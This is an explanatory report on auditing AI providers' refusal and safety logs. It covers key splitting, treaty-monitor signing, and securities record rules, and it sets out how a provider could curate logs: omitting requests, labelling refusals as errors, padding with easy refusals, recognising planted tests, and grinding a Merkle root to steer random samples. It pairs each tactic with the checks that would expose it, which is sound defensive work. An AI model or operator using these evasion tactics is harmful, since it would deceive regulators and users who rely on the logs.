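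In May 2020 attackers broke into the servers of a log run by DigiCert, a certificate authority, through a flaw in the software that managed them. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, announced for the company that the log's signing key had been compromised. The attackers didn't seem to realise they had access to the key, because they were using the servers to run other services. DigiCert froze the log, warned that any receipt from after 7 p.m. on the day of the attack was suspect, and soon announced that it would shut the log down. DigiCert (2020) wrote that it did not believe anyone had misused the key. A thief could also have backdated a false receipt, because the same key signs the time. To trust a receipt dated before the theft, a verifier would have to confirm that the certificate was in the log before the theft.

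Users came to little harm because Chrome didn't rely on any single log. It required two receipts from different logs, so each certificate still had one that the theft didn't affect, as Böck explains in a newsletter on web security. DigiCert's other logs ran on separate systems and escaped the attack. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) explains that Chrome has this rule because it can't tell whether a log misbehaves by accident or on purpose, so its policy has to allow for both. Logs can also go wrong without an attacker. A later issue of the same newsletter, published by Feisty Duck, reported that a log called Sabre had issued invalid receipts.

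An AI provider could register its records with two transparency services that share no owner or servers. The second service helps only if verifiers require both receipts. Otherwise, a forger who has stolen one service's key could pass verification with a receipt from that service alone.

Safety logs lack two features that make the web's certificate logs work. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, so certificate authorities have to take part. Nothing similar rejects an AI system's answer when it lacks a receipt, so law or large customers would have to press providers to log. Certificates are also public, and a site's owner can recognise a false one on sight. A safety log mostly contains hashes of private requests, which a stranger cannot interpret. The user who made the request is the nearest equivalent to the site's owner, but may never receive a receipt under Kamimura's design.

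### Splitting an opening key

An opening key needs more careful treatment than a root, because it exposes what people wrote. If the provider alone holds it, an investigation ends when the provider refuses to hand over the key or goes out of business. If a regulator alone holds it, the regulator can read users' records without anyone's knowledge. A two-of-three split avoids both problems by giving the provider, the auditor and the regulator one share each. Any two of them can combine their shares to reconstruct the key, but a single share reveals nothing about it.

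Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For a small example, let the key be 42, and count on a dial with 97 positions, from 0 to 96, so that 97 becomes 0 and 98 becomes 1. Choose a secret random step, here 31. Move one step from the key to get the provider's share, two steps for the auditor's and three for the regulator's:

- Provider: 42 + 31 = 73.
- Auditor: 42 + 62 = 104, so 7.
- Regulator: 42 + 93 = 135, so 38.

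Any two holders can work out the step and walk back to the key:

- The auditor and the regulator are one step apart. 38 − 7 = 31, and two steps back from 7 is −55, so 42.
- The provider and the auditor are also one step apart. 7 − 73 = −66, so 31, and one step back from 73 is 42.
- The provider and the regulator are two steps apart. 38 − 73 = −35, so 62, which makes one step 31, and one step back from 73 is again 42.

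An auditor who has only the 7 learns nothing, because for every possible key there is a step that produces 7. If the key were 10, for instance, a step of 47 would also produce 7. Real systems use the same arithmetic with numbers dozens of digits long.

The split ensures that nobody acts alone, but it offers no protection against two holders who act together. Their collusion can take two forms, since any two can open the records and any two can also refuse:

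| Who colludes | If they open records in secret | If they both refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and auditor | They learn little that the provider couldn't have seen when it wrote the records | The regulator can't open anything |
| Provider and regulator | A government reads users' conversations with the company's help | The auditor can't open anything |
| Auditor and regulator | They search users' records without the provider's knowledge | The provider can't open anything, unless it kept a copy of the key |

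For an investigation, the most serious case is that the provider and the auditor both refuse to use their shares. It is also the most likely, because auditors depend on providers for access and may depend on them for fees. The auditor's share would be safer with a body that the provider neither pays nor chooses. For users, the worst case is that the provider and the regulator secretly read the logs together. The holders could agree to record every opening, but two holders who combine their shares in private leave no trace. In a stricter arrangement, each holder uses its share to do part of the decryption and sends only the result. The holders never reassemble the key, so nobody can keep it after an approved opening.

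If the provider makes the key and hands out the shares, it can keep a copy of the whole key. Splitting the key then stops the provider from withholding evidence but not from reading it. The three holders (the provider, the auditor and the regulator) can avoid this by generating their shares jointly, so that nobody ever has the whole key. The auditor and the regulator also need copies of the encrypted records, because the key is useless if the provider withholds or deletes the only copy. A holder can still sabotage an opening by giving a false share, which produces the wrong key. A hash of the true key, logged in advance, would let the others detect this. Each record or day should have its own key, so that one justified opening doesn't expose the entire log.

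Splitting a key also affects deletion. Kamimura recommends crypto-shredding, which makes data unreadable by destroying their key. Under a two-of-three split, the provider can't shred evidence by destroying its own share, but it also can't honour a user's deletion request unless another holder destroys a share too.

The table that links pseudonyms to people raises similar problems. In Kamimura's design, a record may identify the requester only by a pseudonymous hash, and a separate table with restricted access connects that hash to an account. The provider needs the table to run its service. But if it has the only copy, it could delete the entry linking one account to a hundred harmful requests, or assign those requests to somebody else. An encrypted copy held outside the company, under the same two-of-three split and with its hash in the log, would expose such a change without giving outsiders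 ongoing access to a list of users.

### Treaty monitors and the problem of mutual distrust

Decades before AI providers faced the problem, arms-control engineers had to work out how parties that distrust each other could rely on the same data. Gustavus Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) describes the solution that Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, reached after nearly two decades. A host country allows equipment on its territory to record whether it is keeping a treaty, and a monitoring country relies on the data. The monitoring country fears that the host will doctor the data, and the host fears that the monitoring country will invent data to accuse it of cheating.

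Sandia's answer was to join two or more private authentication channels, so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. Everyone can still read all the data. A forgery goes undetected only if every party takes part in it, and an outside arbiter can be sure that the data are authentic.

For a safety log, this would mean that both the provider and a device supplied by the auditor or regulator sign each record before it reaches storage. The provider then couldn't rewrite even the last hour of its log, and the outsider couldn't fabricate a record against the provider. Signing should require every party rather than any two of three, because otherwise a provider and a friendly auditor could forge the log. Opening a record should require only some of the parties, since requiring all three would give the provider a veto.

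Simmons assumes that the recording equipment works and that any cheating happens to the data afterwards. That assumption is easier to satisfy for a sensor than for an AI system. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) describes later sensors that sign their data at the source, number every message and destroy their own key if someone opens the case. A safety log could easily number its entries too, which would expose gaps. But a seismometer measures ground motion directly, whereas a signing device in a data centre receives only what the provider's software sends it, so it can't reveal events that the software never logs.

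*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommends public-key methods when many countries take part. If the countries shared a secret key, any of them could forge the data as well as check them. Public verification keys let every country check the data, while only the monitoring station can sign them. The same reasoning applies to an AI log that regulators in several countries want to verify.

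### A named person who must produce the records

US securities law provides for someone else to produce a firm's records if the firm can't or won't. Rule 17a-4(f) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require brokers that kept their required records electronically to give an outside party access to them, and that party had to promise in writing to help regulators retrieve them. According to the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), critics argued that outside access "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats", and the SEC proposed to replace the outside party with a senior officer of the firm. Some commenters, including a company that provides the outside service, objected. One of them argued that an independent route to the records gives firms a reason to cooperate from the start. The SEC compromised and let each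 firm choose either arrangement.

The current text in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, requires either a designated executive officer or an unaffiliated third party to sign the undertaking. If the firm fails to produce a record, the signatory must download it, with any history of changes, in a form that regulators can read. The officer may appoint up to two other officers and three specialists to help but remains responsible. One case the SEC had in mind was a firm that fails financially and no longer has the staff to answer requests.

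A designated officer is a known person who can't claim that somebody else was in charge of the records, but the officer still works for the firm. Only the third party can give the regulator access if the firm resists. If an AI provider named an officer to hold its opening keys, the regulator would therefore know whom to hold responsible but would still depend on the provider for the contents of the logs.

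The rule's history also shows how outside custody can fail. Cloud companies held many brokers' records on their servers but felt unable to promise access because they could not open the encrypted data, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The SEC now accepts a more limited promise from them if the broker can reach its records without their help. Another law firm, Goodwin (2022), reports that the SEC also warned these companies that they could share liability for a broker's violation if they withheld or deleted its records in a dispute, for example over unpaid bills. In a two-of-three split, a single uncooperative holder can't block access, because the other two can still open the records.

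The SEC can't tell from a firm's records alone, even if they are complete, whether the firm has rewritten them. Rule 17a-4(f) requires either storage that nobody can overwrite or a system that records every change and deletion, but the firm may run that system itself, and the rule doesn't require it to send a Merkle root to anyone. A similar rule for AI providers would have to require them to send roots on a fixed schedule, starting before any regulator asks for a record.

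## How a provider can curate its logs, and which checks would show it

Sending out roots on a fixed schedule stops a provider from rewriting its log, but the roots cover only what the provider chose to record. Curation means choosing what to log, keep, label or hand over in a way that makes the record misleading, whether or not anyone intends it. A curated log can consist entirely of genuine records with valid signatures, so it can pass every cryptographic check.

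Suppose, in the example with eight records, the picture for request D broke the provider's own policy, and the provider never wrote records 7 and 8. The log then covers only requests A, B and C. Its three attempts match one output, one refusal and one error, so the completeness invariant holds. The Merkle root is 51. The witnesses will sign it, because they have never seen a later root that contradicts it. The next request's first record will link to record 6, so the chain of hashes has no gap either.

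The drafts that define the invariant differ on how much it protects against this. Yamakawa describes it as "guaranteeing no selective logging", and the later revision 03 repeats the phrase. Yamakawa also argues that once an outside service has the Merkle roots, nobody can feasibly omit events and still present a set that satisfies the invariant. Kamimura uses the same invariant but states that the design can't detect a system that bypasses logging or protect against collusion between the provider and the transparency service.

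Kamimura is right, because Yamakawa's argument works only for records that an outside root already covers, and the draft requires a new root only once a day at its middle level of assurance and once an hour at its highest. In discussing security, Yamakawa concedes that an insider could suppress events before the root is sent out, or invent ERROR records to keep the totals balanced. Yamakawa also assumes that whoever holds the signing key signs only genuine events, and that person normally works for the provider.

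### Other ways to curate a log

A provider can leave out a model or endpoint (an address through which customers' software reaches a model). It might log its public chatbot but omit the version it sells to businesses or an older model with weaker safeguards. The totals in the chatbot's log would still add up. Because records may omit the model's name, a verifier might not notice that a model is missing. The verifier therefore needs a source other than the log that lists everything the provider runs.

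A provider can curate its logs more freely by changing labels. If it logs the picture for request D as an ERROR, the totals become 4 = 1 + 1 + 2 and still balance. It can also log refusals as errors, for instance to hide how often its system turns away lawful questions about sexual health. Under Yamakawa's profile for legal AI, a fact-checking system may go without a refusal record if it logs refusals as errors and adds a marker. Anyone who counts records by type and overlooks the marker will conclude that the system never refuses.

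A provider can raise its refusal rate without falsifying any records by padding the log with requests that are easy to refuse. Suppose users make 1,000 requests that the policy forbids and the system refuses 600, or 60 per cent. Staff then send 9,000 crude forbidden requests that any filter would stop. The log now shows 9,600 refusals out of 10,000, or 96 per cent, although the safeguards are no better. If the records omit the optional account pseudonym and session identifier, a verifier can't see that the same few people sent 9,000 of the requests.

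A provider that keeps records only briefly can lose evidence through routine deletion. Kamimura suggests keeping records for at least six months for voluntary use, two years for regulated use and five years for the highest assurance. Under the six-month period, a complaint that arrives in the eighth month may concern records that no longer exist. Yamakawa lets some providers delete records after two years but makes them keep the outside confirmations of their roots for five, so for three years a verifier could prove that a log had existed but not read it. Providers can have good reasons to delete early. For example, Kamimura lists time-limited retention among the defences against people who guess a prompt and compare hashes. But the provider should set the period in advance and stop deleting when an investigation starts, which Yamakawa requires.

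Finally, the provider can choose what to hand over. It might offer the log for a month with few incidents, or transcripts of only the incidents it handled well.

| Form of curation | Checks most likely to expose it |
|---|---|
| Leaving out a request and its outcome | Receipts in users' hands, planted requests, samples from outside records |
| Leaving out a model or endpoint | Comparison with bills, network traffic and computing use |
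| Logging refusals or outputs as errors | Planted requests, random samples of the errors |
| Padding with easy refusals | Refusal rates for each account, comparison with bills |
| Short retention | Random demands for old records, copies outside the company |
| Choosing the period or the cases | A random choice by the verifier after the provider has sent out the root |

### Comparing the log with other records

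Providers also keep records for purposes other than safety, such as usage-based bills, network traffic records and measurements of computing in their data centres. A verifier can compare the log with these. If the bills for an endpoint cover 10.4 million requests and the log contains 10 million attempts, the provider has to explain the other 400,000. Yamakawa recommends a similar check against the web server's own record of requests to detect invented events. In the example, the web server would have recorded request D and a reply large enough to be a picture, which would contradict both a log that omits D and a log that records D as an error.

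Bills are hard to falsify because customers check them and the company's accounts depend on them, but free users and the provider's own staff don't generate any. Network records cover more of this traffic. The provider may control the equipment, though, so it would be better for a verifier to get the figures from an outside company that hosts the servers or relays the traffic. Computing records can also cover agents that run entirely inside the provider, but they are only a rough guide to the number of requests, because one long task can take as much computing as hundreds of short ones. If a verifier could estimate the number of requests only to within 5 per cent, a provider with ten million requests a day could leave out nearly 500,000 without attracting attention.

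A verifier who compares totals is therefore more likely to notice a missing model than a missing request. If a provider omits 400,000 awkward requests and pads the log with 400,000 easy ones, the log's total will still match its bills exactly, so the verifier would also need to compare the figures account by account.

### Receipts and planted requests

A user with a receipt can expose a single omission, such as request D, because the provider can't supply the matching inclusion proof. For this to work, the system must issue the receipt before anyone knows whether the outcome will be embarrassing. The user must also care about the omission, and somebody who asked for a forbidden picture and got it has no reason to complain. Business customers are more promising, since many keep copies of their own traffic and could compare months of it with the log.

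Verifiers can pose as users instead of waiting for users to come forward. They can send their own requests, keep the replies, and later ask for the matching records. Because they know what they sent and received, they can detect false labels and wrong times as well as omissions.

A planted request is useful only if it resembles the requests the provider would leave out. If a provider hides only the forbidden images it produced, it will still log every harmless test request. The verifier must therefore send requests that sometimes get past the safeguards. This is difficult, and for material such as sexual images of children, it may be a crime without special permission.

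The provider may also recognise the tests and take special care over the accounts that send them. Clues would include a new account, a university payment card, a network address at a regulator's office, prompts copied from a published test set, or hundreds of unrelated requests sent at regular intervals. Verifiers can make the tests harder to recognise by recruiting ordinary users with established accounts and letting them write requests in their own words.

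Meta's handling of scam advertisements in Japan shows that a company can prepare for a test without identifying the testers. Meta's public Ad Library lets anyone search for advertisements on its platforms. According to a Reuters investigation of internal documents, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often searched to find fraudulent advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious results. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

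Meta disputes this interpretation. According to Identity Week, its spokesperson told Reuters that staff check the library because fewer scams there mean fewer scams on the platform, and called the suggestion that Meta intended to mislead "disingenuous". A former fraud investigator at Meta called the practice "regulatory theatre", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The deletions did some good, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. But whatever Meta intended, the popular searches no longer gave a fair picture of the advertisements people saw. An AI provider could get the same result by tuning its safeguards to well-known test prompts. Even an accurate log of those tests would then be misleading.

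### Random sampling after the root has gone out

To stop a provider from choosing what a verifier sees, the verifier can choose at random after the provider has committed itself. The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider sends outsiders the Merkle root and the number of records it covers.
2. The verifier draws record numbers at random.
3. The provider opens those records and supplies an inclusion proof for each.
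4. The verifier compares the contents with the labels and, where possible, with outside evidence of what happened.

Once the provider has published the root, it can't change the sampled records, and the event count keeps it from hiding the end of the log. *CPP Core* (Kamimura, 2026), a related draft, requires verifiers to check the tree's size against the recorded number of events.

The chance of finding a fault follows from simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of faulty records and *n* the number of records drawn. A single draw misses the faulty records with probability 1 − *p*, and all the draws miss them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

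1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the records are faulty and the verifier draws 300, the chance of missing all the faulty ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the chance of detection is 95 per cent. As a rule of thumb, 95 per cent certainty takes about three divided by *p* draws. The work grows quickly as faults become rarer, here on the assumption that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each record:

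| Share of faulty records | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

The size of the log hardly affects these numbers, so 300 draws work as well for a billion records as for a million. A small sample is therefore enough to find common faults, such as refusals routinely logged as errors, but it will probably miss rare, serious ones. If a log of ten million records includes 100 pictures of real people undressed without their consent, those pictures matter more than any error rate. But they make up only one in 100,000 records, so a verifier would need about 300,000 draws to have a good chance of seeing even one.

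A verifier needs fewer draws if it samples where faults are likely. If all 100 faulty records are among the 50,000 outputs that look most dangerous, the share in that group is 1 in 500, and about 1,500 draws are enough. This requires ranking the outputs by risk. Kamimura's draft provides a risk score for refusals but not for outputs, so either the provider would have to add one or the verifier would have to run a classifier on the contents. If the provider does the ranking, it could hide the worst cases by scoring them low.

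If the verifier computes the random numbers from the Merkle root to avoid accusations of favouritism, the provider can also manipulate the sample. Before sending the root, it can change a trivial detail, such as the time in one record, and see which records the new root would select. If 1 per cent of records are faulty and the sample is 300, each attempt has about a 5 per cent chance of selecting no faulty records, so the provider would need about 20 attempts on average, which a computer could make in moments. Taking the random numbers from a public lottery held after the provider sends the root would prevent this.

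A similar method can test retention. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes how a customer can check that a storage company still has the customer's files without downloading them. The customer keeps a small, constant amount of data and asks the company to prove that it still has randomly chosen blocks. A regulator with old roots could demand a few hundred randomly chosen records from last year. It should count every record that the provider can't open as a failure, whatever the reason, because otherwise the provider could claim to have lost the records it wants to hide.

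If request D isn't in the log, no sample from the log will include it. To find omissions, the verifier has to sample requests from an outside list, such as a customer's copies or the web server's records, and look up each one in the log. The same formula applies, with *p* now standing for the share of requests on the outside list that the provider left out of the log.

### Attested logging software

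Kamimura suggests another remedy for omissions, remote attestation, which the draft itself leaves to other standards. Hardware in the server computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in or certified. To check which software the server is running, the verifier compares this hash with that of a version it has inspected.

Suppose the inspected program writes an ATTEMPT record before it passes a request to the model, and holds back the answer until it has written the outcome. The provider then can't drop request D on that machine without changing the program and therefore its hash. If the hardware also releases the log's signing key only to the inspected program, no other program can sign the log's records.

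However, attestation doesn't cover the provider's other machines. A provider could send requests it doesn't want logged to an ordinary server that keeps no log, and every attested server would still pass attestation. The verifier therefore needs to know how many machines run the models, which again requires computing records and inspections of data centres.

Even on an attested machine, the hash identifies the program but doesn't prove that it works properly. If the model's software wrongly reports a refusal as a breakdown, the logger will record an ERROR, as designed. Another program may have blocked or rewritten the request before it reached the logger. The provider may also delete the records afterwards, unless their roots or receipts have already left the company. The verifier also has to trust the hardware's maker, because anyone who extracts the built-in key can sign a false statement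 about the software.

### Faulty data from social media companies

No provider is known to keep a refusal log that outsiders could test in these ways, so the nearest evidence comes from social media companies that gave outsiders data about themselves. Facebook gave a research consortium, Social Science One, figures on how people viewed, clicked and shared web links. The data left out about half of Facebook's users in the United States, but researchers used it for two years believing it covered all users. Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that the dataset contained only users who engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear.

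Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the fault by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts, according to *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021). He was reconciling two sources, although both came from Facebook. Hashes and signatures would not have revealed the fault, because the researchers had received exactly the file that Facebook meant to send.

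The fault had already affected one study's results. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) describe comparing Facebook's figures with those from an independent panel of internet users. Facebook's dataset covered only links shared publicly at least 100 times, so they applied a similar limit to the panel. Fake news then made up 7 per cent of clicks in the panel but 10 per cent in Facebook's data. Their first study had left open whether the gap had a harmless cause, such as a difference between phones and desktop computers. After Facebook supplied data for the missing users, its figure fell to 7 per cent, matching the panel.

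The omission had made Facebook look worse, because the users it left out clicked on fake news less often. That makes a plan to flatter the company unlikely, though Smith reports that one researcher feared Facebook was undermining the research on purpose. Whether or not the omission was deliberate, researchers lost months of work and some doctorates were put at risk.

In September 2023, the European Union opened a public database under its Digital Services Act (DSA), which made a much larger test possible. Large platforms must submit a record of each decision to remove or restrict content and also publish periodic reports with totals. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' own reports.

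X had the most inconsistencies. Its report listed about 2.05 million actions in 54 days, but it submitted only 466,400 records to the database in 100 days. In the report, X attributed 74 per cent of its actions against accounts to automation, but in every database record it stated that automation had played no part. X also claimed to have acted on every item on the day it appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible without automation. TikTok classed 45 per cent of removals as automatic in its report and 95 per cent in its records, although the two periods overlapped only in part.

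Other oddities had innocent explanations. Snapchat attributed a few hundred records to notices from "trusted flaggers" before any national authority had granted anyone that status under the DSA. It had an internal programme of the same name and had probably confused the two. Facebook and Instagram reported that they removed most content automatically but marked none of their records as fully automated, perhaps because staff later review how accurate the automated decisions are. The researchers disagree with that reading of the rules, but no check of a log's integrity could settle a disagreement about a definition.

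The EU then standardised the reports, starting with the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, repeated the comparison for that period with 630 million records from the same eight platforms. The figures below cover actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, in millions:

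| Platform | Records in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

YouTube's reported figures for advertisements agree with the database to within 2 per cent, so the company can evidently produce matching numbers. Yet its report on users' content lists about 176 times as many actions as the database contains. For actions that followed notices of illegal content, Snapchat had 1.76 million records in the database but reported fewer than 3,000 actions.

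These gaps don't prove concealment. A company that wanted to hide its decisions would be unlikely to publish a total that contradicts its records. X's reports were far more complete than its records, which suggests to the researchers that separate teams prepared them. Differences in counting rules or reporting software could also produce large gaps. Trujillo and colleagues say they can't establish the causes from the data or tell which source is closer to the truth.

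They recommend automatically validating the reports before publication, possibly with hashes of the submitted files. Validation would catch some careless mistakes, such as TikTok's use of country codes instead of languages. Hashes would reveal only later changes to the files. Comparing the database with a platform's report can't reveal actions that the platform left out of both. To find those, a verifier would need evidence that the platform didn't write, such as a user's own copy of a removed post.

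## Opening the logs without exposing users or trade secrets

A verifier has to know what a request was to judge whether a system was right to refuse it. Kamimura's draft requires the provider to store only a hash of the prompt, not the prompt itself, so that the log doesn't become a collection of harmful material. Suppose one user asks an image generator for a naked picture of a classmate, another asks for a diagram for a breast cancer leaflet, and the system refuses both as "non-consensual intimate imagery". The two refusals look alike in the log, so a verifier can confirm that the system recorded them but can't tell that one of the requests was harmless.

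The ban is in the definition of the log record, so it may not stop a provider from keeping the conversation somewhere else, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The hash would then show whether the text the provider later produces is the original. But somebody still has to see that text, which may contain a user's medical history or a company's source code. It may also reveal how the safeguards work, because anyone who could compare thousands of refused prompts with their risk scores would learn which wordings score low.

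### Guessing the text behind a hash

A hash hides a prompt only if nobody can guess the prompt. In Kamimura's sample record, guessing reveals that the hashes for the prompt, the attached picture and the user were made from "Hello World!", "test" and an empty string. These are placeholders, so they expose nobody, but the same method works on real prompts.

An attacker can list likely prompts, hash each one and look for matches in the log. A thousand ways of asking for a naked picture, combined with 100,000 names, make 100 million guesses. A computer that hashes a billion texts a second can test them all in a tenth of a second, and a match reveals both the request and the intended victim. Long, unusual prompts are safer because the attacker must get every character right. Kamimura suggests access controls, limits on the rate of queries and short retention. Access controls and rate limits don't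 help once someone has an evidence pack and can test guesses on their own computer.

A better defence is a salt, a random value, different for each record, that the provider adds to the prompt before hashing it. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so testing a single prompt with every salt would take about 10²² years at a billion guesses a second. The salt has to stay secret. Websites often store salts next to password hashes. Those salts slow down attackers who want to crack many passwords at once, but a salt stored that way wouldn't protect one easily guessed prompt. Kamimura's draft doesn't mention salts, although the hash in VeritasChain's developer guide does include a secret value.

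A user who has kept the prompt and received the salt can prove what they asked without the provider's help. Anyone who has the salt but not the prompt, such as a regulator, can only test guesses. The provider should therefore use a separate salt for each record and release salts one record at a time. If an encrypted copy of the prompt exists, whoever controls the decryption key can read it, so no single party should hold that key.

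Using a different salt for each record also hides repeated prompts from auditors. Without salts, identical prompts have identical hashes, so an auditor would notice if somebody had sent the same forbidden request 9,000 times to raise the refusal rate. A provider could compromise by using one secret value for all of a day's records. Auditors could then see repeated prompts within a day, but anyone who obtained the value could test guesses against all of that day's prompts.

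### Deleting a record by destroying its key

Users may ask a provider to delete what they wrote, but removing a record from a Merkle tree changes the root. Crypto-shredding avoids this problem. The provider encrypts each text with a separate key and puts a hash of the encrypted text in the log. To delete a text, it destroys that text's key. The hash stays in the log and every inclusion proof still works, but nobody can read the text unless a copy of the key survives in a backup. If the log contains only a salted hash, destroying the salt makes it impossible to test guesses at the text against the hash.

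Kamimura recommends both crypto-shredding, which makes data unreadable by destroying its encryption key, and retention for up to five years or more, but doesn't explain which should take priority. A provider could keep a record for five years but destroy its key in the first week. An auditor could then prove that something had happened but not find out what. Both a user who made abusive pictures and a provider whose safeguards failed to stop them have a strong reason to want the data deleted.

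A US court has already faced this conflict. In May 2025, in the copyright case that The New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI, the magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to "fight any demand that compromises our users' privacy". In a later motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that, since the suit began, OpenAI had destroyed billions of conversations that users had deleted or chosen not to save. The plaintiffs regard these conversations as lost evidence, but many of the users would say OpenAI did what they asked.

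A provider can reduce the conflict by setting rules before any dispute. It could wait a fixed period before destroying a key, suspend destruction during an investigation, and log the date and reason each time. It could also keep the keys to a small random sample of records in shared custody for longer. It would have to tell users that some deletion requests would take years to carry out as a result.

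### Five ways to give access

If the text still exists, a provider can let a verifier learn from it in at least five ways. All of them depend on the log containing the right records.

| Access | What the verifier learns | What it must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted sample | The text left visible | The provider's redactions | Removing private details from every record |
| Reading room | Whatever it finds in the time allowed | That the provider supplied all the data and working computers | Travel, supervision and limited tools |
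| Searches run by the provider | Answers to the questions it thought to ask | That the provider searched the whole log properly | Engineering work, and revealing its suspicions to the provider |
| Attested hardware | The output of an agreed program | The chip's maker and the program | Special equipment and slower processing |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether one exact statement about hidden data is true | The mathematics | Computation, which is prohibitive for large models |

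### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The copyright case shows how hard it is to produce a redacted sample that both sides accept. OpenAI compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where it can search them only by a few details, such as the date. OpenAI (2025) explained in a court brief that it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every mention of The New York Times, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. The plaintiffs first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The plaintiffs, rather than OpenAI, picked the conversations from a list of metadata.

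OpenAI began to remove names, contact details and identifying numbers. In October 2025 it proposed to hand over only the relevant conversations, which it would find using search terms and n-gram matching, a method that looks for short runs of words that also appear in the plaintiffs' articles. For the remaining conversations, the parties would see only labels from classifiers, not the text. The plaintiffs and their expert had estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of conversations were relevant to their works, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. In OpenAI's view, the court would expose almost 20 million irrelevant conversations to find about a thousand relevant ones.

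In November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample by the 14th or within seven days of finishing removing identifying details. She cited a case between music publishers and Anthropic, in which a court had ordered Anthropic to produce a full sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the court in that case never had to weigh users' privacy. In a letter about the deadline, OpenAI (2025) warned that handing over the logs before it had finished removing identifying details would greatly increase the privacy risk. Wang refused to reconsider, and in December she told OpenAI to give the same conversations to a second group of plaintiffs, who were suing over books.

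OpenAI argued, with good reason, that removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous or harmless. The text may still describe someone's illness, immigration status or trading strategy. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI also complained that the court had let the Times withhold its own chat logs to protect similar information, while ChatGPT users had no chance to object.

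The court relied on three safeguards. The sample was far smaller than the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, the company was removing identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see the data. OpenAI answered that a smaller sample didn't help the people whose conversations were in it. It cited an appeals court ruling on wiretapped telephone calls, which held that a protective order doesn't undo the initial disclosure to the other side. District Judge Sidney Stein considered the privacy interest weaker in this case because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which keeps them in the normal course of business. In January 2026 he found Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

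Sharing the ChatGPT sample was somewhat less dangerous than the AOL release, because AOL published its data, while the sample went to lawyers and experts under a court order. But the order can only deter people from misusing what they read, and users might reasonably object to any stranger reading about their illness.

OpenAI had to hand over the sample while its objection was pending. The version it delivered on 15 December contained more than 19 billion redactions, which an AI tool had applied. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust". It supplied a more readable version on 22 January, a week before the end of fact discovery, the stage when the parties gather evidence. The News Plaintiffs complain that even this version hides some of their names and web addresses, which they needed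 to search for.

The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI altered the sample. It replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs say this was 10 per cent of the sample, though their own figures seem to put it closer to 9. They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched material from the web to answer a question. Much of the evidence for this is blacked out in the public copy of their motion.

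In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected works, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. In July the plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations as evidence and to find that the logs show ChatGPT systematically reproducing their work. OpenAI's spokesperson called the accusations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade users' privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). The company filed its opposition in August. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the publishers were still waiting on 2 November for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide issues without a trial.

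Hashes could have settled some of these arguments. If OpenAI had given an outsider the root hash of its conversation logs before the lawsuit, the plaintiffs could have checked which conversations were originals and which were replacements. A provider can also hash each sentence of a conversation with its own salt, then hash the results together to get one hash for the conversation. To redact a sentence, it supplies the sentence's hash instead of the words. A verifier can still recompute the conversation's hash, which shows that the visible sentences are genuine and that every omission is marked.

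This doesn't show whether the hidden sentences were really private. A neutral person, such as a court-appointed expert, would have to read some of them. As with faulty records, a random sample of a few hundred would be enough to reveal a common fault. Only the neutral reader would see the hidden text.

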